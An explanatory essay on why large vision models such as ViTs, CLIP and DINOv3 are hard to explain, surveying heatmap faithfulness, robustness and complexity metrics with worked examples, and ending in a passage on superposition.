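# Why large vision models are hard to explain

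## What a large vision model is and what it means to explain one

A large vision model is a neural network trained on a very broad collection of images and then reused for many tasks, from sorting photographs to reading medical scans. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that an automatic procedure adjusts during training. Anyone who has the weights can inspect them all and repeat every step of a calculation, but it is still hard to say why the model gave a particular answer. This matters most in fields such as medical diagnosis and driving, where someone is accountable for the decision.

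A large vision model is a foundation model that takes images or video as input, alone or together with text. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for any model that learns from broad data and that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is incomplete by itself and supports whatever others build on it, so its flaws pass into every system adapted from it. Researchers disagree on whether networks that learned only from ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, have seen broad enough data to count, so the survey *Explainability for Vision Foundation Models* (Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues, 2025) leaves them out. Models that only generate pictures raise somewhat different questions.

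### How an image passes through the network

The model's encoder turns an image into embeddings, which are vectors (lists of numbers). Most large encoders are vision transformers, or ViTs. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced the ViT by applying the transformer, a design from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible.

For example, the encoder in one version of CLIP, a widely used model from 2021, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, divides them into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and has 12 blocks of layers, vectors of 768 numbers and about 86 million weights (*Beyond SAEs*, 2026). Each image yields 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a weight matrix converts into a vector of 768 numbers, the patch token. (The two numbers match only by coincidence at this model size.) The encoder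 then adds a learned vector for the patch's position. Before training, these position vectors hold no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn the two-dimensional layout of images from examples. The encoder also adds a 197th vector to the sequence, the class token, which starts out the same for every image and is used to gather information about the image as a whole.

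All 197 vectors go through the 12 blocks in turn. If z stands for the vectors that enter a block, the block computes

z′ = MSA(LN(z)) + z

and then

z″ = MLP(LN(z′)) + z′.

LN rescales the vectors. MSA is multi-head self-attention, which moves information between tokens, and MLP is a small two-layer network that processes each vector separately. The plus signs mean that each step adds to the vectors instead of replacing them.

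Self-attention runs in parallel units called heads, and this encoder has 12 per block. Each head computes three shorter vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. For each token, the head compares the query with the keys of all 197 tokens, converts the resulting scores into positive attention weights that sum to one, and uses these to compute a weighted sum of the values. A single head produces 197 × 197 = 38,809 attention weights for one photograph, and the whole encoder produces about 5.6 million. The final class token usually serves as the summary of the image. In the original ViT, a last layer converts it into scores for the possible classes, while CLIP maps it into a space that images and texts share.

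In convolutional neural networks (CNNs), an older type of image network, each layer combines only neighbouring parts of the image, so information spreads outwards layer by layer. In a ViT, any patch can influence any other from the first block on. A patch token that leaves the last block still has a place in the grid, but it may hold information from anywhere in the image.

### What the network learns from

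Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their ViTs on labeled images, adjusting the weights until the output matched the labels as well as possible. Their largest dataset, Google's in-house JFT, had 303 million images in 18,000 classes. The larger ViT did worse than the smaller one when trained on ImageNet alone, and the full benefit of larger models appeared only with JFT. The researchers' explanation is that a CNN has assumptions about images built into every layer, and a ViT must make up for this with data.

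*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. The model computes an embedding for every image and text in a batch, and training makes each image's embedding more similar to that of its own text than to those of the other texts in the batch. SigLIP, a later model from Google, instead classifies each pair separately as matching or not, which makes very large batches less computationally demanding, according to *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026).

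Self-supervised training uses no labels or captions to specify which visual properties the network should record. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's successor to the DINOv2 encoder. Training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, and cuts each image into two large crops and eight small ones. The student learns to match the teacher's output for a different crop of the same image, and to fill in the embeddings of patches hidden from it. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. An automatic procedure selected the main part of the data, 1,689 million images, from about 17 billion public Instagram images.

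During long training runs, Siméoni and colleagues measured how similar the embedding of one patch was to those of all the others. After 200,000 steps, the similar patches lay on the same object. By 600,000 steps, unrelated patches had become similar too, and patch tokens were drifting towards the class token. Accuracy at classifying whole images kept rising, but performance at outlining objects fell. They fixed this with "Gram anchoring", which penalises the student when the similarities between its patches depart from those in an earlier copy of the network. Patch tokens can therefore become less reliable descriptions of their patches even while the model improves by the usual measure.

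### How people use a trained encoder

A linear probe is the least compute-intensive way to apply an encoder to a new task. The developer freezes the encoder's weights and trains a single linear layer on its embeddings. For a yes-or-no question about a scan, such a layer on the 86-million-weight encoder needs fewer than a thousand new weights. Each answer is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in the embedding, but the sum is hard to interpret because no one knows what those numbers mean. Fine-tuning also continues training the encoder itself on the new task. *UltraBench 2* (2026) uses both methods to test general-purpose encoders on ultrasound images. Some medical groups instead train their own encoder with a general recipe. *HERO* (2026), for example, uses methods from DINOv3 to train an encoder for tissue slides in cancer medicine.

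Zero-shot use needs no further training. A user of CLIP writes the possible answers, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the model picks the text whose embedding is most similar to the image's. The CLIP paper tested this on more than 30 datasets. Users can therefore apply the same frozen encoder to tasks its developers didn't plan for.

In a multimodal chat model, the encoder is only the first stage. A small network called the projector converts the image embeddings into a form that the language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) lists the encoders in several such families. InternVL3.5 uses an encoder of 300 million weights in models of up to 14 billion, and one of 6 billion in its 241-billion version, about 2.5 per cent of the total. An explanation of the encoder alone therefore covers a small part of the model. Some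 designs drop the separate encoder and give image patches directly to the language model. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) found in its experiments that these designs needed roughly three times the computation to match a model with an encoder, at every size from 0.6 to 6.4 billion weights.

### Growth in size

LeNet, a CNN from 1998, had 60,000 parameters, according to Kazmierczak and colleagues. The ViTs of 2020 had between 86 million and 632 million. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) built a ViT with two billion parameters in *Scaling Vision Transformers*. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) built one with 22 billion in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, when the largest comparable ViT had four billion. *Deeper Inside Deep ViT* (2025) gives the exact count as 21,743 million, about 360,000 times as many as LeNet.

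| Encoder | Blocks | Numbers per vector | Weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 12 | 768 | 86 million | Dosovitskiy and colleagues |
| ViT-Huge | 32 | 1,280 | 632 million | Dosovitskiy and colleagues |
| DINOv2, largest | 40 | 1,536 | 1.1 billion | Siméoni and colleagues |
| DINOv3, largest | 40 | 4,096 | 6.7 billion | Siméoni and colleagues |
| ViT-22B | 48 | 6,144 | 21.7 billion | *Deeper Inside Deep ViT* |

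The line does not keep rising. The largest encoders in recent use, such as DINOv3 and the 6-billion encoder in InternVL3.5, are well below the mark of 2023, and in chat models most of the weights now sit in the language part. (The survey's own chronology would suggest a stranger history, since it prints 1.5 trillion parameters for the language model GPT-2 of 2019. The correct number is 1.5 billion, as Bommasani and colleagues have it.)

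Many people work with models much smaller than the largest ones. Siméoni and colleagues trained compact networks to imitate their encoder of 6.7 billion weights, and report that one with about 300 million comes close to the original on a variety of tasks. The DINOv3 versions in *UltraBench 2* have between 86 and 307 million weights. *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic* (2026) tests 18 vision encoders with 22 million to 7 billion weights. So the network behind a medical result may well be at the lower end of this range, which is still hundreds of times the size of LeNet.

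### What counts as an explanation

In their survey, Kazmierczak and colleagues call a model explainable if it gives details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand. The explanation is the information the model gives for this purpose. They treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms because researchers have never agreed on a difference. A good explanation must be more than plausible, and one of the five properties they expect of it is faithfulness (they call it "trustworthiness"), which is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computed.

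The simplest case is a model that needs no separate explanation. Suppose a clinic sorts skin spots with a decision tree of three questions: whether the spot is wider than six millimetres, whether its border is irregular, and whether it has changed within a year. For any patient, the path through the tree is a complete explanation of the result. A doctor can dispute each step, or change one answer to see what the result would have been.

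A full record of a ViT's calculation would be just as faithful, but for the 86-million-weight encoder it would contain about 17 billion multiplications per photograph, too many for anyone to use. It would also be hard to interpret. Unlike the tree's questions, which are about things that have names, the network's intermediate numbers are unlabeled, and one number may help represent several unrelated properties. The survey notes that even simple kinds of model, such as decision trees and linear models, stop being transparent when they have too many parameters.

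Researchers have two ways to explain a model that people cannot read directly. They can compute a post hoc explanation for the finished model without changing it. The best-known example is the heatmap, or attribution map, which scores each pixel or patch for its contribution to the output. Or they can build a model that is explainable by design, in which part of the computation can be read as the explanation. A concept bottleneck model, for instance, first scores an image for named properties such as "striped" or "has wings" and then picks the class from these scores alone. Kazmierczak and colleagues stress that such a model is still not transparent in the way a short decision tree is, because the network that produces the scores remains opaque.

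Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation, such as a heatmap, concerns a single prediction, while a global one concerns the model as a whole, such as a list of the images that most strongly activate a given neuron. Both can be post hoc. A concept bottleneck can also supply both, because the concept scores for one image are local and the fixed weights from concepts to classes are global. In *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis on large vision models, Fel (2024) adds explanation through data, which looks for reasons in the model's training examples. Fel also points out that a heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a prediction but not what the model detected there. A bright patch over a lung could mean that the model responded to a tumour, a rib or a mark from the scanner, and a doctor checking the diagnosis needs to know which.

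### Hard to explain, and used to explain

Kazmierczak and colleagues write that foundation models have an "ambiguous position" in this field. Their complexity makes them particularly difficult to explain, yet researchers increasingly use them to build explainable systems. Of the 122 papers in the survey, which runs to January 2025, 96 present explanation methods that use foundation models, and only 26 address the problems of explaining the foundation models themselves.

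CLIP makes concept bottlenecks more practical. They used to require a dataset in which people had marked every concept in every image, but CLIP can score an image for any concept that someone can put into words. However, the score for "striped" comes from a network that nobody can interpret. According to the survey, it is unclear whether the score reflects stripes in this picture or an association from CLIP's training, such as one between stripes and the savannah. The survey's conclusion describes an "inherent tension" and suggests accepting the foundation model as an opaque component while making everything after it mathematically explainable. That is a reasonable engineering compromise, but it leaves open whether the embeddings reflect what is in the picture or associations from training.

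Large vision models are usually said to be hard to explain because of their size, their architecture and the breadth of their training. In *Foundational values for foundation models*, an essay on medical imaging, Baxter and Germani (2026) point first to size and depth. They add that the models may be too unwieldy for established post hoc methods such as Grad-CAM, a heatmap technique from the era of CNNs, and that developers lack information about how uncertain the weights are. They also expect that in any one application many neurons will be active without contributing meaningfully to the prediction, because the network was trained to support tasks that nobody had specified yet. If so, broad training would make a model harder to explain in a way that size alone does not. Baxter and Germani base their argument on reasoning, not measurements.

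The effects of size, architecture and training data are hard to measure separately because the three usually change together. DINOv3 is larger than a typical CNN of 2016, has a different architecture and learned from about a thousand times as many images as ImageNet contains. If a heatmap method works on the older network and fails on DINOv3, the failure alone does not show which difference is responsible. Architecture also affects the choice of training data, since the ViT's lack of built-in assumptions is a reason to train it on hundreds of millions of images. The informative comparisons hold two of the factors fixed, for example by testing one architecture at several sizes on the same data, or two networks of the same architecture and size with narrow and broad training.

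## What an explanation is expected to be, and how each property is tested

Researchers have drawn up many lists of the properties that a good explanation should have. Kazmierczak and colleagues collected 17 of these lists, the shortest with three entries and the longest with 36, and merged them into five properties:

- Faithfulness: the explanation is true to the model.
- Robustness: the explanation changes little when the input changes slightly.
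- Complexity: the explanation is simple but still informative.
- Generalisability: the method works for many different models.
- Objectiveness: different people agree on what the explanation shows.

One of the 17 lists, from a 2023 review by Nauta and colleagues, has twelve properties: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity, covariate complexity, compactness, composition, confidence, context, coherence and controllability. Correctness is the same as faithfulness, continuity is close to robustness, and compactness is part of complexity. Contrastivity (whether the explanation for "dog" differs from the one for "cat") and controllability (whether the user can adjust the explanation) have no clear place among the five. Kazmierczak and colleagues mention coherence under generalisability, but Nauta and colleagues use the word for agreement with what people already know,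 which is closer to objectiveness.

The survey also sorts 53 tests by property. Nineteen of them concern faithfulness, 16 objectiveness, ten robustness, five generalisability and only three complexity.

### Faithfulness: removing parts of the image

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a large network's answer in advance, so researchers can't check a heatmap against a known solution. Instead, they change the image and compare the effect on the output with the scores in the heatmap. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced two tests of this kind, deletion and insertion. The deletion test removes pixels or patches in the order of their scores, highest first, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If there are n parts and f_k is the output after the first k have gone, the area under the curve is

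A = (1/n) × Σ (f_{k−1} + f_k)/2, for k = 1 to n.

A small area is good because it means that the parts with high scores did support the prediction. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the parts, again highest score first. In this test, a large area is good.

For example, a model might have the output f = 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1c + 0d on an image with four patches, where each letter is 1 if the patch is present and 0 if it is missing. A correct heatmap ranks the patches a, b, c, d. Deleting them in this order changes the output from 1 to 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the area under the deletion curve is 0.25. With the reverse ranking, d is deleted first, the output goes from 1 to 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0, and the area is 0.75.

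For the correct ranking, insertion gives 0, 0.6, 0.9, 1 and 1, with an area of 0.75. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, giving a score of 0.5 for the correct ranking and −0.5 for the reverse. *There is More to Attention* (2025) describes a similar score that compares removal in the two opposite orders.

These tests need many runs of the model. Removing the 196 patches of a photograph one at a time takes 197 runs of the encoder, including one on the intact image. With CLIP's 86-million-weight encoder, that is more than three trillion multiplications for one heatmap, so researchers often remove several patches per step.

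The result also depends on how pixels are removed. Petsiuk and colleagues list several options, such as setting pixels to zero or a constant grey, blurring them, or cropping the image. Each can introduce false evidence. For example, if an oval region is added to a plain canvas, the classifier may classify it as a balloon. They therefore used a blurred canvas for insertion, but constant values for deletion, because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

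More generally, an image with grey holes is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the output may fall because the image is strange and not because evidence is missing. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls this a fundamental limitation of perturbation tests. To address it, the ROAR test also removes the pixels from the training images and retrains the network. This is rarely practical for a model with billions of weights, and the result describes the retrained network instead of the original. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) compared fillers for models that read documents as text, layout and image. They replaced a random 10, 25, 40 or 80 per cent of the features with each candidate filler and measured how well the model still performed.

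According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp heatmaps score better on deletion, while spread-out ones score better on insertion because they add more secondary information early on. The paper prefers deletion because it starts from the real image and stays close to it for the first steps, whereas insertion starts from an artificial image.

A deletion score is hard to interpret without comparing it to the score for a random order. The random score averages 0.5 in the four-patch example, but for a real network it has to be measured. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) measured it on images of semiconductor wafers. For a small ViT, the area was 0.22 for the heatmap and 0.48 for random pixels. For DenseNet121, a CNN, it was 0.54 for the heatmap and 0.51 for random pixels, so the heatmap was slightly worse than chance.

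### Faithfulness: comparing the size of the effects

Deletion and insertion use only the ranking of the patches. Two other tests also use the scores themselves. Faithfulness correlation picks many random sets of patches, adds up the scores φ in each set S, and compares the sums with the drop in the output when those patches are missing:

FC = corr( Σ_{i in S} φ_i , f(x) − f(x without S) ).

A value of 1 means that the drops are exactly proportional to the sums, apart from a constant. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues defined, measures the squared error instead:

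INFD = E[ (φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ],

where I is a random change to the image and E is the average over many such changes. Low values are good. The table applies all three tests to four heatmaps for the model f = 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1c. The correlation uses all six pairs of patches, and infidelity removes one random patch at a time.

| Heatmap scores for a, b, c, d | Deletion area (low is good) | Faithfulness correlation (high is good) | Infidelity (low is good) |
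|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct, times three: 1.8, 0.9, 0.3, 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Reversed: 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.75 | −0.90 | 0.20 |
| Constant: 0.25 each | 0.50 (random order) | undefined | 0.05 |

The tripled map has the right ranking and proportions, and it gets perfect scores on deletion and correlation. On infidelity it ranks last, behind a map that has everything backwards. This is reasonable if the scores are meant to give the amount by which the output would fall, but not if they are only meant to show which patches matter most. Users looking at a coloured overlay usually can't tell the tripled map from the original, since most software rescales the colours.

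### When the evidence is redundant

Now suppose that the model needs only one of two patches, as in f = max(a, b) with a = b = 1. Removing either patch alone leaves the output at 1, so a test that removes one patch at a time finds no evidence in either. The output falls only when both are removed. A photograph of a dog may work this way if the head alone or the body alone is enough for the model to answer "dog".

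Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, report a similar effect in real networks. They calculated the faithfulness correlation for 118 pairings of a heatmap method with a network, most of them involving a type of vision transformer. The average for every pairing was between −0.072 and 0.085, while scores for single images typically varied by 0.23 around the average. They attribute this to the networks coping so well with missing regions that masking hardly changes the output, so an accurate heatmap scores no better than a poor one.

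They conclude that the scores are indistinguishable from noise, which is a little too strong. An average over 100 images, the number in their main benchmark, is about ten times as precise as a score for one image, so a value of 0.085 may well differ from zero. But a correlation that weak would be of little help in choosing between methods. They also have an interest in the conclusion, because they propose their own heatmap method and judge it by other criteria. Their argument is still plausible, and it implies that the better a network recognises partly hidden objects, as developers want it to, the less these tests can reveal about it.

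One remedy is Shapley values, from game theory, which average each patch's contribution over all the orders in which the patches can be added. With max(a, b), whichever patch comes first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each patch gets 0.5. With 196 patches, there are far too many orders to try them all. Nishankar and colleagues divided each image into larger segments and sampled 64 orders, and they did this for only 50 images.

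### Robustness

A standard test of robustness is maximum sensitivity. It compares the heatmap Φ(x) for an image x with the heatmaps for slightly different images x′, and takes the largest difference:

S_max = max ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖, over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

The number r limits the size of the change. Researchers can't test every possible x′, so they usually sample some at random. Average sensitivity takes the mean of the differences instead of the maximum. Lower values are better for both measures.

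A high value can be the fault of the explanation method, but it can also come from the model. A gradient map shows how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each patch. For the earlier example f = max(a, b), with brightness values a = 1.00 and b = 0.99, the map gives 1 for a and 0 for b. If b rises to 1.01, the map gives 0 for a and 1 for b. The output has changed by only 0.01, but the distance between the two maps is √2, or about 1.41. Both maps correctly describe how the model responds to tiny changes, and any method that kept the map the same would hide the model's switch from responding to a to responding to b.

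### Complexity

Sparseness measures how far a heatmap concentrates its scores on a few patches. It uses the Gini index, which economists use for the inequality of incomes. If v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ … ≤ v_n are the scores without their signs, from smallest to largest, and V is their sum, then

G = 1 − 2 × Σ (v_k / V) × (n − k + ½)/n, for k = 1 to n.

The correct map in the four-patch example has G = 0.5. A constant map has G = 0, and a map with a single nonzero score has G = 0.75, the maximum for four patches. Another common measure is the entropy of the scores, −Σ p_k ln p_k with p_k = v_k / V, which is low for simple maps. The entropy is 0 for the map with a single nonzero score, 0.90 for the correct map and 1.39 for the constant map.

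Kazmierczak and colleagues ask for explanations that are both simple and informative, but these two formulas measure only simplicity, so a map with one bright patch in an arbitrary place gets the best possible score on both.

### Generalisability and the weight-randomisation test

Generalisability should mean that a method can explain many different models, and the direct way to check is to try the method on them. Nishankar and colleagues tried 14 existing methods on ten architectures and found none that was reliable on every family of vision transformer.

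However, most of the tests that the survey lists under this property do something else. The best known is weight randomisation, or MPRT. The researcher computes a heatmap for the trained model, replaces the model's weights with random numbers, and computes the heatmap again for the same image. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* compares the two maps by their Spearman rank correlation. If there are no ties, it is

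ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d_i is the difference between the two ranks of patch i. If the trained model gives the ranking a, b, c, d and the random one gives b, d, a, c, the differences are 2, 1, 1 and 2. The squares add up to 10, and ρ = 1 − 60/60 = 0. Identical rankings give 1.

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a heatmap that stays the same when the weights are randomised can't be describing what the trained network learned. It may only be tracing edges in the photograph. A low correlation between the heatmaps from before and after randomisation is therefore good. Researchers usually treat this as a test of faithfulness, and it is hard to see why the survey puts it under generalisability, except that it involves two versions of a model. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (Akhtar, 2023) has a separate property for such checks, "sanity preservation",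 alongside fidelity. That seems better, because the test can only rule methods out, and a method that produced new random numbers each time would always pass.

Some of the survey's other choices are also debatable. The survey lists monotonicity under robustness, but Saifullah and colleagues use it to test faithfulness. Monotonicity roughly checks whether the output keeps rising as features are added in order of their scores. The survey also lists FID and LPIPS under faithfulness. These metrics apply to counterfactual explanations, which are edited images that change the model's answer, and they measure how realistic the edited image looks or how close it is to the original. Neither measures whether the edit reveals what the model's answer actually depends on.

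### Objectiveness and human judgement

Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that researchers can test the other four properties by changing the inputs and observing how the model responds, but they need human-labelled data to test objectiveness. Their table includes two exceptions, both for written reasoning, which they class as tests of faithfulness even though these tests compare the model's text with a reference answer.

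A simple test for concepts is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of concepts that two lists share divided by the number of distinct concepts across both. If a model explains "zebra" by "striped", "four legs" and "mane", and a person writes "striped", "four legs" and "hooves", the similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. Sentences can be compared using measures from machine translation such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a text shares with a reference. These measures test whether an explanation matches a reference that somebody wrote, not whether people agree with one another, and a different person might have written a different reference.

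The PASTA metric covers both heatmaps and concept explanations, which usually have separate tests. In outline, people rate a collection of explanations, and researchers train a function g so that

g(e) ≈ r(e),

where e is an explanation and r(e) is its average rating. The function can then estimate the rating of a new explanation. This is why the survey's table has PASTA as the only test of objectiveness that needs no reference explanation: the human judgement went in earlier, during training. How well it works for an unfamiliar kind of image or explanation depends on whether the original raters saw anything similar.

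People can judge whether an explanation is clear and makes sense to them, but they can't tell from the picture alone whether it is faithful. Petsiuk and colleagues made this point about the common practice of comparing heatmaps with boxes that people have drawn around objects. If a network recognises cows by the grass, a heatmap that highlights the grass is correct but gets a bad score because the box is around the cow.

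Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, compared human results with automatic ones. They showed 62 people photographs of angry and happy faces and uncovered between 5 and 60 per cent of the pixels, starting with those that a heatmap method had scored highest. Each person answered 300 times. The human results gave a clear ranking of the three methods, from best to worst: guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and the plain gradient. The network's accuracy on the same partly covered images gave no consistent ranking. The small network was right only about 59 per cent of the time, so the automatic result may be partly due to a poor model. People who saw the most helpful heatmaps also tended to repeat more of the network's mistakes.

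### Conflicts between the properties

A constant heatmap is perfectly robust because it never changes, but it is the same for every image and model, so it generally contains no information about either. A sparseness test would detect this, but some faithfulness tests do not. Average Drop multiplies the image by the heatmap and measures how much confidence the model loses. A map of all ones leaves the image unchanged, so the model loses no confidence and the map gets a perfect score. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes this problem and shows that adding a complexity test does not fully solve it, because naive maps can be constructed to do well on both tests. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* reports that Poppi and colleagues made a deliberately absurd map called Fake-CAM and found that it could beat leading methods on existing tests.

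Simplicity can also conflict with faithfulness. If the output is f = 0.25(a + b + c + d), all four patches matter equally, so the correct map is constant. A map that highlights only patch a looks clearer and has a much better sparseness score, but it leaves out three quarters of the evidence. The deletion test gives both maps the same score, because removing the patches in any order gives an area of 0.5. Infidelity is 0 for the constant map and 0.19 for the sparse one.

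The most serious conflict in practice is between faithfulness and what people find plausible. If a network recognises pneumonia by a mark from the scanner, a heatmap that highlights the lung will look more convincing to a doctor than one that highlights the mark, even though it misrepresents what the network used. Tuning an explanation method to human ratings could therefore make it worse at revealing the errors that people need to find.

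*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, which means that they carry nearly the same information. Suppose that features a and b are collinear, and that the same training procedure produces a model that relies more on a with one random seed and a model that relies more on b with another. A faithful ranking must put a above b for the first model and b above a for the second, so it changes when someone retrains the model. The only way to keep the ranking stable is to call a and b a tie, but then it is no longer complete, since a complete ranking puts every feature above or below every other.

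The proof takes only a few lines, and the researchers checked it with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They found that retraining could change the order of the most important features in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. Their main examples are tables of data, such as credit records, but neighbouring patches in a photograph often look alike, so the assumption seems realistic for images too. They propose averaging the scores over at least 25 separately trained models and accepting ties. Hardly anyone could train an encoder of several billion weights that many times.

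Here, an explanation is "stable" if it changes little when the model is retrained, and "robust" if it changes little when the image is slightly altered. A hospital that uses one frozen encoder for years may not care whether another training run would have led to a different explanation. Stability would matter more to someone who wants to draw conclusions about the disease from the heatmaps, or who has to justify decisions made before and after an update.

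There is less theory about how the other properties limit each other. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defined high faithfulness, low sensitivity and low complexity as goals and developed ways to improve explanations on one of them at a time, but left their interaction to future work.

### Whether the tests of faithfulness agree

Even tests of the same property can contradict each other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine infidelity together with two tests that researchers first developed for text. Both apply to a set R of the parts that an explanation marks as important:

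sufficiency = f(x) − f(only R),

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R).

The marked parts should be enough for the prediction, and removing them should weaken it, so sufficiency should be low and comprehensiveness high. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Redundancy is enough to produce such a case. Let f = 0.6 × max(a, b) + 0.4c, with all patches present, and compare an explanation that marks only a with one that marks only c. Patch a alone gives an output of 0.6 and patch c alone gives 0.4, so sufficiency is 0.4 for a and 0.6 for c, and a is the better explanation. But removing a changes nothing, as b takes its place, while removing c lowers the output by 0.4. By comprehensiveness, c is better. (The word "sufficiency" also has another meaning in this field. In *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing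 Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it means that two inputs with the same explanation should get the same prediction.)

Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither test is mistaken. Everyone agrees that an explanation should accurately represent the model's behaviour, but that leaves three choices open: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response of the model counts in favour of the explanation, and how to combine the results. They argue that these choices have to depend on the explanation's purpose, and give the example of the notices in which American lenders must state the main reasons for refusing a loan. The law and the format of the notice settle some of the choices, but not all. The same reasoning applies to a medical scan. A doctor who wants to know whether the diagnosis would stand without a suspicious mark needs the comprehensiveness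 test, while one who wants to know whether the lesion alone would justify the diagnosis needs the sufficiency test.

This account convincingly explains why the tests differ in principle, but the evidence on how often they differ in practice is mixed. Tomsett and colleagues, as summarised in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), found that several popular tests correlate only weakly, so the best method on one is often the worst on another. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* reports that the rankings from ROAR, insertion, deletion and a further test, ROAD, do not usually agree. Saifullah and colleagues, however, found moderate to strong agreement among several metrics of faithfulness and complexity when they applied 17 metrics to 13 explanation methods, with four models and eight datasets. They considered two metrics unreliable, monotonicity and the version of infidelity that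 adds random noise. Their models processed documents, though, and removing words may be easier than removing pieces of a photograph, because words are natural units.

Agreement between tests would not prove much, since two tests can share the same weakness. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that a test that checks whether deleting relevant pixels lowers the model's confidence could not separate real heatmaps from random ones. Fel found that deletion, insertion and a version of faithfulness correlation all poorly predicted whether heatmaps were useful to people. Some newer methods also optimise for the tests themselves. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* optimises heatmaps directly for the insertion and deletion areas, and *DeepFaith* (2025) combines ten faithfulness metrics into a framework for training a network that produces explanations.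 Such methods may be good, but a high score on the tests they were optimised for is not independent evidence of that.

For now, the sensible approach is to use several different tests and report where they disagree, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends. The test settings, such as what replaces removed pixels, also matter, as does a comparison with a random heatmap.

### How often researchers run such tests

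Many papers do not evaluate their explanations quantitatively. Kazmierczak and colleagues cite a review by Nauta and colleagues, covering methods from before the use of foundation models, in which about 58 per cent of papers did so. Kazmierczak and colleagues found that only 36 per cent did among papers whose methods build on foundation models. That is about 35 papers if the figure refers to all 96 in their survey that propose a method. The two counts cover different kinds of paper, so the gap does not prove that standards have fallen.

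The form of the explanations is part of the reason. Older methods mostly produce numbers for pixels, and most of the tests above are designed for such numbers. Methods with foundation models often produce sentences, concepts or edited images, each of which needs its own test. Researchers who generate text can borrow measures such as BLEU, but those who build concept bottlenecks often show only a few examples. Some also call a method explainable because it writes out its reasoning in steps, as a person might, and such reasoning is harder to measure than a heatmap. When researchers do measure explanations, they often test objectiveness and much less often the other four properties.

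## Why the features inside a large model are hard for people to read

To find out what a model detected in an image, and not only where, researchers have to interpret the numbers inside the network. The simplest approach is to take a single unit (a neuron or channel), collect the images that activate it most strongly, and look for what those images share. This works for some units, such as those in the early layers of InceptionV1 (an older CNN also known as GoogLeNet) that clearly detect curves. Other units respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Researchers call these units polysemantic.

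### More features than units

The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the storing of more features than there are units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a direction in the space of the network's internal vectors. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are almost at right angles. If the network uses these almost perpendicular directions, a strong response to one feature looks like a weak response to others. This does little harm when each image contains only a few features.

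The smallest case has three features and two units. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with colours. Red, green and blue each get an arrow of length one, with 120 degrees between any two:

red = (1, 0), green = (−1/2, √3/2), blue = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The overlap, or interference, between two features is the inner product of their arrows, which is −1/2 for every pair. The first number in each arrow is the first unit's response to that colour, so this unit responds to all three colours, by 1 to red and by −1/2 to both green and blue. The second unit responds by about 0.87 to green and −0.87 to blue. Someone who examined the units one at a time would therefore not find one that represents a single colour.

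A later layer can still recover the colours, at least roughly, by taking the inner product of the two-number vector with each arrow and setting negative results to zero.

| Red, green, blue in the image | Two units | Inner products | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.2, 0 | (0.9, 0.17) | 0.9, −0.3, −0.6 | 0.9, 0, 0 |
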